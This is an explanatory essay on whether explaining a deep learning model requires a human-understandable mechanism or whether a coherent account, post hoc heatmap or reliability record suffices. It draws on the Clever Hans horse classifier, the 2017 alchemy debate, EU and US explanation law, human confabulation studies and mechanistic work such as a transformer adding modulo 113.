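# Does explaining a deep learning model require a mechanism people can understand, or is a coherent account enough?

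## What is meant by a mechanism, a coherent account and an explanation

Deep learning builds computer programs by training them on examples, without anyone writing the rules. The resulting program is called a deep neural network, or model. Such models label photographs, translate text and answer questions, and people who rely on them sometimes want to know why a model produced a particular result. Researchers and philosophers disagree about what would count as an answer. Some want the model's inner workings explained in terms a person can follow. Others accept an account that fits the model's behavior, or good evidence that the model is usually right.

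### From a photograph to a label

Take a network that labels photographs. A photograph enters as a long list of numbers, the brightness values of its pixels. The first layer of the network multiplies these numbers by numbers of its own, the weights, adds up the products and passes each sum through a simple function. The resulting list of numbers is that layer's activation, and it serves as the input to the next layer. In symbols, unit $j$ of layer $l+1$ computes

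$$x_j^{(l+1)} = g\left(\sum_k w_{jk}^{(l)}\, x_k^{(l)} + b_j^{(l)}\right)$$

where the $x_k$ are the numbers from the layer before, the $w_{jk}$ are weights, $b_j$ is a fixed offset and $g$ is the simple function, which in many image networks just replaces negative sums with zero. The last layer yields one score for each possible label.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) follows an image through a convolutional network, a type of model best known for image recognition. Small grids of weights slide across the image, and each grid produces a map of where some pattern occurs. Further steps merge neighbouring values to make the maps smaller. Early layers respond to edges and curves, later ones to more complex shapes, and a final step turns the raw scores into probabilities. Every step is arithmetic that anyone with the weights and enough time could do on paper.

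Nobody chooses the weights, though, or decides that a particular one should help to find ears. Training usually starts from random weights. A short program feeds the network labelled photographs, measures how far its scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times, until the network works.

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) compares understanding a network's code with understanding the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and people understand those lines well enough to teach them to students. The trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, operation and activation, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording know feels able to say how the network tells a cat from a dog.

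Lillicrap and Kording argue that a complete list falls short of understanding because people understand things through short descriptions, and some things have none. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. No one has found such rules for Go in centuries of writing instructional books, and whatever short list a player learns, the rules left off it still matter a good deal. Recognising objects is probably more like Go, because much of what a person knows about, say, balloons (they are rubber or foil, and often in the hands of children or clowns) is detail that no one could derive from a principle. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that people could not make sense of even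 the compressed versions.

They also suggest that success would mean describing a trained network well enough for people to write an equally good network directly, without training. Their claim that understanding has to be compact rests partly on the intuitions of people in the field, as they more or less admit. They leave open that someone may meet this demanding standard one day, but nobody has done so for large language models. Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company publishes its research into the insides of models, introduces the subject with the remark that "nobody really knows how they work internally". In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* reported that the team behind the page had shifted its effort away from a full account of mechanisms and towards work likely to help with safety sooner.

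### The classifier that found horses by a copyright tag

A model can work well for reasons that nobody suspects, and the best-known case concerns photographs of horses. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. One was a deep network. The horse case arose in the other, a Fisher-vector classifier. This older design measures edges and texture in many small patches of a picture, summarises these measurements in one long list of statistics, and scores that list with a single set of trained weights.

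The two models did almost equally well on horses. Their average precision, which measures how consistently a model ranks photographs with a horse above those without one, was 80.45 per cent for the older Fisher-vector model and 81.60 per cent for the deep network. The gap across all 20 classes was much wider, at 59.99 against 72.12 per cent, so the Fisher-vector model was oddly good at horses. The horse scores alone gave no reason for suspicion.

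The researchers then used layer-wise relevance propagation, a procedure that *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) had extended to Fisher-vector models. It passes the model's score for a label backwards through the computation, dividing it at each step in proportion to each part's contribution, until every pixel has a share. The shares are then drawn in colour as a heatmap. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher-vector model's highlighted a small copyright tag in the lower left corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. The organisers had collected the pictures automatically from Flickr, where horse photographs very often carried a watermark, and according to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), neither they nor the contestants noticed the tags for many years.

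A heatmap is only suggestive evidence, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing the photographs. When they cut out the tag, the Fisher-vector model's score for "horse" dropped markedly, and in the published examples the model no longer detected a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the model detected a horse. Cutting out the tag barely changed the deep network's output.

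The horse classifier relied on the tag only some of the time. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heatmaps for horse photographs by similarity, they found the tag in two of the four groups. Of the other two, one centred on the horse and rider and the other on the wooden hurdles of show jumping. Deep networks can fail in the same way. The deep network in the same study recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make a photograph square, since the padding around an aeroplane is usually plain blue. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network trained to pick out horses as anomalies among other pictures also depended on the watermark, and gave high scores to bars, grids and fences.

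Researchers name such failures after Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Germany in the early 1900s by tapping out the answers to sums with a hoof. An official commission investigated in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied who asked the questions, whether that person knew the answer, and whether Hans could see them. Hans got 50 of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he could not. He was responding to people's posture and faces, which tensed as the taps neared the right number and relaxed when he reached it. *Do Owners Have a Clever Hans Effect on Dogs?* recounts that the episode made animal behaviour researchers wary enough to design apparatus that keeps the animal and the experimenter apart.

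### What people ask to have explained

An explanation can cover one output, such as why a model labelled a particular photograph a horse, or the model's general behaviour, such as how it tells horses from everything else. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call these local and global explanations in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards agency NIST. A true local explanation can mislead people about the model's general behaviour. The model may have labelled one photograph a horse because of the hurdle and the next because of the tag, so someone who took the hurdle for its general method would be wrong about the second photograph.

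People also ask why "horse" is the correct label. The answer is a justification based on the photograph, which shows an animal with a mane, hooves and a rider. A justification can be sound and have nothing to do with the computation that produced the label. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, separate "why did this behavior manifest?" from "why is this behavior correct?", and only the first is a request to explain the model. The two questions are easy to confuse when the model is right, because a good justification gives the reasons one would hope the model used.

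### Six terms

Philosophers of science use **mechanism** to mean a set of parts whose organised activities bring something about, and Rabiza applies the idea to neural networks. A model's mechanism is its parts, what each does, and how they work together to produce an output. To explain a model mechanistically is to name those parts and state how the output would change if one of them changed. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, give an example from 2025. Researchers asked Claude Haiku 3.5, an Anthropic language model, for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. An internal feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced that feature with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". An intervention is a deliberate change like this one, made to test whether the output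 changes as the explanation implies.

**Coherence.** An account of a model is coherent when nothing the model does, now or later, contradicts it. Jacovi and colleagues, who make coherence their standard for a successful explanation, illustrate it with a ball under a cup. Someone who believes the ball still exists expects to see it when the cup is lifted, and does. Predictive coherence is the part of coherence that requires the model to go on to do what the account leads one to expect.

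**Reliability** is how often a model's outputs are right under stated conditions, whether or not anyone can explain them. Hans the horse was right 89 per cent of the time when he could see the questioner and 6 per cent of the time when he could not, so neither figure alone fairly describes his reliability.

**Post hoc explanation.** Some explanations come from a separate procedure run after training to account for an output. The heatmap of the horse photograph is an example. The procedure behind it uses the model's internal computation, but Phillips and colleagues point out that many other procedures need only the ability to submit inputs and read outputs.

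An explanation is **faithful** to the degree that it describes what actually produced the output. The heatmap that highlighted the copyright tag was faithful at least in this respect, since removing the tag changed the result. Faithfulness is harder to measure in general because researchers cannot directly observe a model's decision process in readable form. They rely on indirect tests instead, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that their results can vary across tasks and models.

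An explanation is **plausible** to the degree that it convinces a human reader. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. The judge assumes that the explanation describes the model's real reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because it has legal consequences. The paper adds that people cannot identify faithful explanations by inspection, because anyone who could would already understand the model and not need the explanation. This argument seems right about inspection, but it doesn't rule out testing faithfulness by experiment. For example, a heatmap that highlighted the corner of a photograph was an implausible explanation of how a model recognised a horse, but editing the photograph confirmed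 it.

### Two accounts that fit every test

A coherent account of a model is different from an accurate model. Suppose someone tests the tag-reading classifier on photographs of fifty horses, none with a copyright tag, and it misses every horse. The account "it labels a picture a horse when it finds the tag" correctly predicts all fifty results, even though the classifier got them all wrong. Conversely, Hans was nearly always right when the questioner knew the answer, but the popular account of how he did it was false. Phillips and colleagues likewise distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of a decision, and note that a correct decision may come with an incorrect explanation, or the reverse.

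In the real photographs only a fifth of the horses had the tag, so a suspicious researcher could have compared the model's scores on tagged and untagged horses. Suppose instead that every horse photograph, in training and in testing, has the tag, that no other photograph does, and that the classifier labels every test photograph correctly. The researcher can no longer make that comparison. One person says the classifier's output depends on the horse's shape, and another says it depends on the tag. Both accounts predict "horse" for exactly the same test photographs, so both are coherent with everything anyone has seen, and most people would find the shape account more plausible.

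No number of additional photographs of the same kind would show which account is right. But the accounts describe different mechanisms, and they imply different outputs for a horse without a tag and for a car with one. A mixed account, in which either cue is enough, also fits the test results. Šekrst and Geld describe the same difficulty in research on language models, where investigators often study a more readable substitute for the original network: if faithfulness is judged by matching outputs, two mechanisms that always give the same outputs in tests count as equally faithful.

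People who think an explanation requires a mechanism would call this classifier's output explained only once people can identify the parts that respond to the shape or the tag and say what changing them would do. Those who ask for coherence would accept an account of the classifier as long as nothing the classifier does, now or later, contradicts it. Those who accept a post hoc account would be satisfied with an explanation that a separate procedure computes afterwards, such as a heatmap of the photograph. Those who look to reliability would do without an explanation if tests had shown how often the classifier is right under the conditions in which people mean to use it.

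## The argument that unexplained results are magic for which nobody can answer

### The alchemy dispute

In December 2017 Ali Rahimi, a researcher at Google, received a prize at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for work he had published ten years earlier. In his talk, he said that machine learning had become alchemy. Alchemists discovered useful things, including metallurgy, glass-making and several medicines, but they also believed they could make gold. According to Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017), Rahimi was uneasy because machine learning systems now governed healthcare and mediated public debate. He wanted society's systems to rest on "verifiable, rigorous, thorough knowledge, and not on alchemy".

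One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside a network while it trains. Practitioners use it because it tends to improve training, and Rahimi complained that nobody understood why. In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), a follow-up post, he and his fellow prizewinner Benjamin Recht added that the technique "works amazingly well in practice", a line Rahimi had meant to include in the talk but left out in a moment of panic. They also withdrew one piece of evidence from the talk, a training run that failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague had since traced the failure to an ordinary bug, in which a setting of 0.999 became 1 and the program divided by zero. They stood by two other examples, in which adding the same numbers in a different order led to a very different training result.

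Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, replied the next day in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, calling the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics. He added that theorists prefer simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it matters in practice. He also complained that researchers had abandoned neural networks for over ten years because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks worked.

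In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi narrowed the complaint. He wrote that what deep learning researchers do "looks like magic" to a newcomer because the researchers talk about entire models and not about small building blocks. He thought the problem was more with teaching than with theory, and asked people with LeCun's intuition to pass it on through simple experiments and simple theorems. LeCun agreed about the teaching but doubted that simple theorems about neural networks would always exist, since nobody has exact general solutions for fluid flow or for three bodies moving under gravity either. Lillicrap and Kording similarly suspect that some things have no short description.

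LeCun's examples show that people can build something before they understand it, but not that they can safely depend on it at that stage. Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, renews the charge of "alchemical" experimentation and draws the opposite lesson from history, that reliable technology typically grows out of theory, as rocketry grew out of physics. The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because LeCun is talking about invention and Nguyen about reliability. Neither offers more than a handful of cases.

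Both sides in 2017 were arguing about methods. A complete theory of batch normalisation would explain why it improves training but not why a bank's model refused a loan applicant, and someone could find the reason for the refusal without any general theory of training. Synced's journalist conflated the two problems, presenting the talk as a complaint that researchers often can't say why a model gives a particular output. In their written replies, Rahimi and Recht instead asked for controlled experiments on techniques. Still, the remark about healthcare points to a further worry, about people who had no part in building these systems but have to live with their decisions.

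### From no explanation to no answer

That worry is the basis of an argument about accountability, which goes roughly like this:

1. When a decision seriously affects someone, some person or organisation must be able to answer for it.
2. To answer for a decision is to give the reasons that actually operated in making it.
3. When a model makes the decision, the reasons that operated lie in the model's mechanism.
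4. So if nobody understands the mechanism, nobody can answer for the decision.

Someone who accepts the conclusion can either try to work out the mechanism or, as the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin recommends, replace such models in serious decisions with ones that people can understand from the start.

The first premise is hard to dispute if it covers only serious decisions. Nobody has to account for how a phone sorts holiday photographs. The premise also rightly places the duty on a person or an organisation, since a model can't pay compensation or be dismissed. But "answer for" also has a looser sense. A manufacturer may have to pay for the harm a faulty product does even if no one ever learns why it failed, and a bank could reverse a bad refusal and compensate the customer without explaining anything. The argument needs the stricter sense, in which answering means giving an account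 to someone entitled to one.

The second premise is true of only some decisions. Suppose a lender refuses a woman a loan because of her ethnic origin but tells her that her income is too low. Her income may really be too low under the lender's own rules, so the stated reason would justify the refusal. The lender has still wronged her, and she can't tell that from the stated reason. Judging whether a decision was discriminatory requires knowing the reasons that actually led to it.

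Mathematicians who have checked a proof, however, can answer for the theorem without knowing how the model found the proof. Similarly, a benefits office could have an official decide a disputed claim afresh and defend the new decision on its merits. English and American juries normally give no reasons for a criminal verdict. The courts rely instead on rules about who may sit on a jury and what evidence it may hear, and on the possibility of appeal. A tested record of reliability might also partly substitute for reasons, though it would not help the woman whom the lender refused.

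The third premise is right about the last stage of a decision. Given the applicant's data, whatever made the model produce a low score is somewhere in the model. But people made earlier choices, and they can answer for those however opaque the network is. Someone at the lender chose the training data, decided what the model should predict and set the score below which the lender refuses. An applicant who narrowly misses that cutoff may find the reason for it more useful than any fact about the network. Similarly, the horse classifier relied on the copyright tag because of where its training pictures came from, which nobody could have learned by inspecting its weights.

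The conclusion also depends on an unstated assumption that people can't discover the operating reasons unless they understand the mechanism. I think this is the weakest point, and a small invented example shows why.

Suppose a lender gives 2 points for each €1,000 of monthly income and 3 points for each year at the current address, takes off 10 points for each missed payment, and refuses anyone who scores below 20. An applicant earns €3,000 a month, has lived at her address for four years and has missed one payment. Her score is

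$$(2 \times 3) + (3 \times 4) - (10 \times 1) = 8$$

and the lender refuses her. With four more years at the address she would have scored 20 and got the loan. Without the missed payment she would have scored 18 and still failed. Anyone can work this out from the formula. Now replace the formula with a neural network that nobody understands. The lender can still change one item in her application, run the network again and see whether the refusal turns into an acceptance. The results are true statements about what the decision depended on, and nobody has looked inside.

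This method has limits. In the points system a year at an address is always worth 3 points, but in a network the effect of one item can depend on all the others, so what holds for one applicant may not hold for the next. Testers also learn only about the features they think to change. A lender can vary every box on an application form, but a photograph has no list of features to work through. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut out the copyright tag only after it was highlighted in a heatmap, which draws on the model's internal computation. The accountability argument is therefore much stronger for models that read photographs or free text than for models that score forms.

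### What the law requires

Courts and legislators have had to decide how much an organisation must explain. In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her a poor risk. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision rests solely on automated processing. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and it supplied a score that showed very good credit standing, which contradicted the decision to refuse her.

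The Vienna court hearing the dispute appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive much more information, including the data the agency had used about her, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also thought the agency should give her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the other information.

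The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different view in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). It found "a genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism", but held that neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would satisfy that right, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", even if the calculation is complex. The court suggested that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. In the invented example, that would mean telling the applicant about the four extra years.

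The ruling requires the main factors and some account of the difference they made, but despite the word "mechanism", it does not oblige anyone to name a model's parts and say how they work together. The account must also be true of the calculation that took place, so the agency had to explain how the real profile came to differ from the flattering score. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), refers to customers understanding which data the company used and how it used them. The judges linked these requirements to appeal, reasoning that people can't properly contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

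The EU's AI Act covers decisions that organisations base on the output of "high-risk" systems, in fields such as employment, education and essential services. Under the current text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person seriously affected by such a decision can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. An employer could probably comply by saying that software ranked the candidates, that only the top twenty got interviews, and that a missing qualification counted against this candidate. That explanation gives the main factors but not the model's mechanism, which the wording does not require.

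Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, as the Austrian Social Ministry (2025) had told consumers it would, but it may not have much effect yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) did not change Article 86, but it postponed the rules that classify these systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 (see also the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). A company could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then, so nobody can claim the right. The Act mostly won't apply to systems already in use by that date unless their design changes significantly, although public authorities must make theirs comply by August 2030. An opinion article from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, gives a different reason to expect limited impact, which is that Article 86 applies only where no other EU law provides the same right, and the GDPR already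 provides part of it.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. The official interpretation from the CFPB, the federal agency for consumer finance, requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons and accurately describe the factors they considered or scored. It adds that a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant", and that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. A notice can therefore list "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short. The applicant in the example would learn that her address and her missed payment had counted, but not that clearing the missed payment alone would have made no difference. Like the European court, the US rules require lenders to give the main factors, but they demand less than the court does.

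As of late 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has withdrawn much of its guidance, but American lenders still have a duty to give accurate reasons for credit decisions. The agency withdrew 67 guidance documents on 12 May 2025, though the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025) notes that this was not necessarily final. PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists among them a 2022 circular warning lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving accurate reasons. Regulation B and its official interpretation stayed in place. An amendment took effect on 21 July 2026, but the changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concern discrimination and special credit programmes and do not affect the notices that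 give applicants these reasons.

The European court and the American agency both accept something like the second premise for the decisions they cover, since each insists on the factors that actually counted. None of the three laws extends the third premise to the parts of a model. But a lender that uses a neural network still has to find out which factors counted, and if its method is wrong, a customer who appeals will contest the wrong thing.

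### Whether people could pass the same test

Judges, doctors and loan officers also make serious decisions, and we don't expect them to explain those decisions by describing their neurons' activity. John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics hold opaque models to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. We explain people's actions by citing their beliefs and desires, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called taking the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues think explanations of a model's decisions should stay at a similar level. On this view, "She had missed several payments" would be a better kind of explanation for refusing a loan than a description of the network's architecture.

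Their objection draws on evidence that people's explanations of themselves are often wrong. The classic source is Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when the experimenters asked for reasons, and when they asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone said no.

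In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to influence a later answer. A student who had learned "ocean" and "moon" was more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. The word pairs roughly doubled the share of target answers, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students rarely mentioned the words when explaining their answers, and said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their own behaviour by picking a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would, and that they can be right, but mainly when the real cause is also plausible.

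The stocking experiment is less decisive than it looks. Perhaps people examined the pairs from left to right and the last one seemed to them to have a finer knit. "I liked the knit" would then be an honest and even accurate report of the final step in their choice, although position had influenced that step without their noticing.

Petter Johansson and colleagues (2005) avoided this problem in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a conjuror's trick with a hidden second card to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 46 of 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent, and no more than 26 per cent even when the researchers included suspicions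 voiced afterwards. People who missed a switch explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to details that only the rejected face had. The researchers compared these explanations with those for real choices and found no clear difference in emotion, detail or certainty.

A feature of the rejected face cannot be why someone preferred the other one, so at least some of these explanations were invented, and the people giving them did not know it. Choosing between two strangers' faces takes a few seconds and commits nobody to anything, whereas a judge writes reasons with the evidence to hand and expects another court to read them. A judge's reasons may still be invented, but neither experiment measures how often this happens when more is at stake.

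Even if people mostly invented their explanations, that would not make invented explanations good enough. Raising the lower standard would also remove the double standard. The woman who was refused a loan because of her ethnic origin gains nothing from learning that a human loan officer might have deceived himself about his reasons. Institutions also do not simply take people at their word. A tribunal that doubts an employer's stated reason for a dismissal can look at how the employer treated other staff, read the emails and cross-examine the manager.

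Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making*, go further and defend a double standard. They argue that algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people in some kinds of situation, and they apply the argument to automated transport. Suppose a driverless car runs a stop sign that someone has put stickers on. If a human driver did this, hardly anyone would ask for more explanation than "I took the sign for a speed limit." But that explanation is of little use to engineers who have to stop every other car with the same software from making the same mistake.

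There are other reasons for asking more of models than of people. A model's quirk affects everyone who applies to the bank, not just one loan officer's customers. People also have long experience of how other people go wrong, and models go wrong differently. Nguyen describes systems that are superhuman at some tasks and fail at very basic ones. It is also easier to ask more of a model, because a lender can run one application through it a thousand times with a single item changed. This wouldn't work with a loan officer, who would remember the first attempt.

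Most of these reasons support explanations that someone has tested against the model's behavior, which is more than people usually provide but less than a mechanism. Repair comes closest to requiring a mechanism, but even there, engineers who discover that stickers cause the error can retrain the network on signs with stickers without knowing which of its parts had responded to them. However, they will not know whether some other, untested mark can still fool the retrained network.

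## The case that an explanation must give the mechanism

In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue for mechanisms by pointing to failures that nobody thought to look for. Their example is CLIP, an image model that learned to match pictures from the internet with the text beside them. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Kästner and Crook say that nobody could have foreseen this from ordinary reliability testing, and that highlighting the label would not explain why CLIP relied on it rather than on the fruit. Researchers who examined the inside of the model found neurons that respond to text as well as to images. Anyone who knew about those neurons would expect labels on other objects to cause errors too.

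The example slightly overstates the value of knowing the mechanism, since someone who tried a dozen labels would have learned the same thing without looking inside the model. But knowing about the neurons gives people a reason to try labels at all.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, are more concerned with what justifies believing a model. A person who trusts a model only because it has usually been right is treating it as an oracle. Researchers who look for mechanisms want to base their belief on how the model computes its predictions. On this view, the reason for a prediction is already inside the model, and the researcher's job is to extract it.

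### Mechanisms in the philosophy of science

These writers borrow their standard from work on biology and neuroscience, much of it by the philosopher Carl Craver. By this standard, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, an explanation should show how organised parts produce the phenomenon. A 2007 diagram by Craver, which Rabiza reproduces, shows a system's activity above the activities of its parts. Each part's activity can in turn be explained by the part's own components. For example, a neuron's firing is one activity in an account of a brain circuit, and the opening and closing of ion channels is the mechanism that produces it.

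This standard excludes many statements that people ordinarily call explanations. "The heart exists to pump blood" gives the heart's purpose but leaves out the chambers, valves and muscle. "The rod expanded because metals expand when heated" cites a law. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who use both examples, count the second as mechanistic only if it includes the fact that the atoms vibrate harder and sit further apart on average. A formula that reproduces a system's behaviour perfectly may also fall short. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers call such a model merely descriptive if it isn't meant to capture what causes what.

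James Woodward, another philosopher of science, is usually cited for a different requirement, that an explanation should show what would happen if something were changed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi illustrate this with a bad explanation. Ice cream sales are high on days with shark attacks, so each helps predict the other. But banning ice cream would not stop the attacks, because hot weather increases both.

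The lender that reruns its network with one item changed meets Woodward's requirement without naming any of the network's parts. People who insist on a mechanism also want to know what would happen if the parts were changed. Their best reason is that testing a network from outside shows only the effects of changes someone has tried, while knowledge of the parts should help predict the effects of other changes. This claim is partly empirical, and the cases below bear on it.

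### Treating a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook propose that researchers study a complicated network as biologists study an organism, by breaking its behaviour into smaller tasks, finding which parts perform each task and, where possible, rebuilding the behaviour from what they have learned. Their main example is work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah's team generated images that excited particular neurons as strongly as possible, sorted the neurons into families, and found one family that seemed to detect curves. They then traced its connections back to the input. The circuit spans five early layers, contains about 50,000 adjustable numbers, and assembles short edges into lines and lines into curves.

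To rule out the possibility that the neurons were responding only to a few familiar curved objects, the team tested them with artificial curves in different colours, filled and unfilled, and the neurons still responded. One of the researchers also set the weights of a curve detector by hand, using the same design, and it responded to test images much as the original did. For one small part of one network, this comes close to meeting Lillicrap and Kording's test of writing an equally good network without training.

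Rabiza describes image networks in the same way, with filters and circuits as the entities and operations such as convolution as the activities. Rabiza thinks heatmaps help researchers find parts worth investigating but do not amount to a full mechanistic explanation.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be *model-level*, meaning that it explains the network rather than the product built around it. A chatbot also includes a method for choosing each word from the network's probabilities, and perhaps a search tool, so someone who explains its behaviour by reading its written reasoning is explaining the whole system. The explanation must be *ontic*, meaning that the things it names exist. "The aether pushed the bottle, and the bottle pushed the pen off the desk" has the right step-by-step form but fails because there is no aether. It must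 be *causal-mechanistic*, meaning that it runs from cause to effect without gaps. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten atoms" names real things but skips the steps from the atoms to the weight. Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, meaning that some possible result would show it to be wrong.

They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps match the model's too, by which they mean that the states it predicts at each layer closely match the model's actual activations there.

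The ontic condition is probably the hardest of the four to apply, because a network does not come with its parts marked. Williams and colleagues doubt that there is one true way to divide it up. Some tools for finding features return more and finer features when the researcher changes a setting, and researchers have no principled way to pick the right number. Williams and colleagues would choose whichever division best supports understanding and control for the purpose. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that the best explanation depends on who wants it and why, although they hold that a trained network contains a single ideal explanation. The disagreement matters if the rival divisions lead people to expect different results from the same experiment, but not if they differ only in detail, as a description of an organ differs from a description of its cells.

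None of these writers thinks that every explanation has to give a mechanism. Kästner and Crook want to keep heatmaps and similar methods, and they accept that finding a mechanism might be worth the effort only where the stakes are high. But they claim that methods that don't look for a mechanism, however many one applies, will not reveal how a network works as a whole.

### A network that adds by going round a circle

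One of the most complete explanations of this kind is of a network that only does addition. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to add modulo 113. This means adding two whole numbers between 0 and 112 and keeping the remainder after division by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Clock time works the same way with 12, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock. The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 8 comes after 7.

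The trained network places the numbers around a circle and adds them by adding angles. It first converts each input into a cosine and a sine, which fix a point on the circle. Then it combines the two points using identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the two inputs and $w$ is the angle between one number and the next. Finally, the network gives every possible answer $c$ a score:

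$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the highest score goes to the $c$ that equals $a+b$, ignoring complete turns.

The clock sum 10 + 5 is small enough to do by hand. With twelve numbers on the circle, $w$ is 30 degrees, so 10 sits at 300 degrees and 5 at 150 degrees. The cosine and sine of 300 degrees are 0.5 and −0.87, and those of 150 degrees are −0.87 and 0.5. The identities give

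$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (0.5)(-0.87) - (-0.87)(0.5) = 0$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (-0.87)(-0.87) + (0.5)(0.5) \approx 1$$

The point with cosine 0 and sine 1 is at 90 degrees, the position of the number 3. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 each score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on one circle, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer's 1. The network widens this gap by adding up the scores from five circles. On each circle, a step from one number to the next covers a different angle, $w_k = 2\pi k/113$, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52. If the circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the numbers on either side of it about −2.

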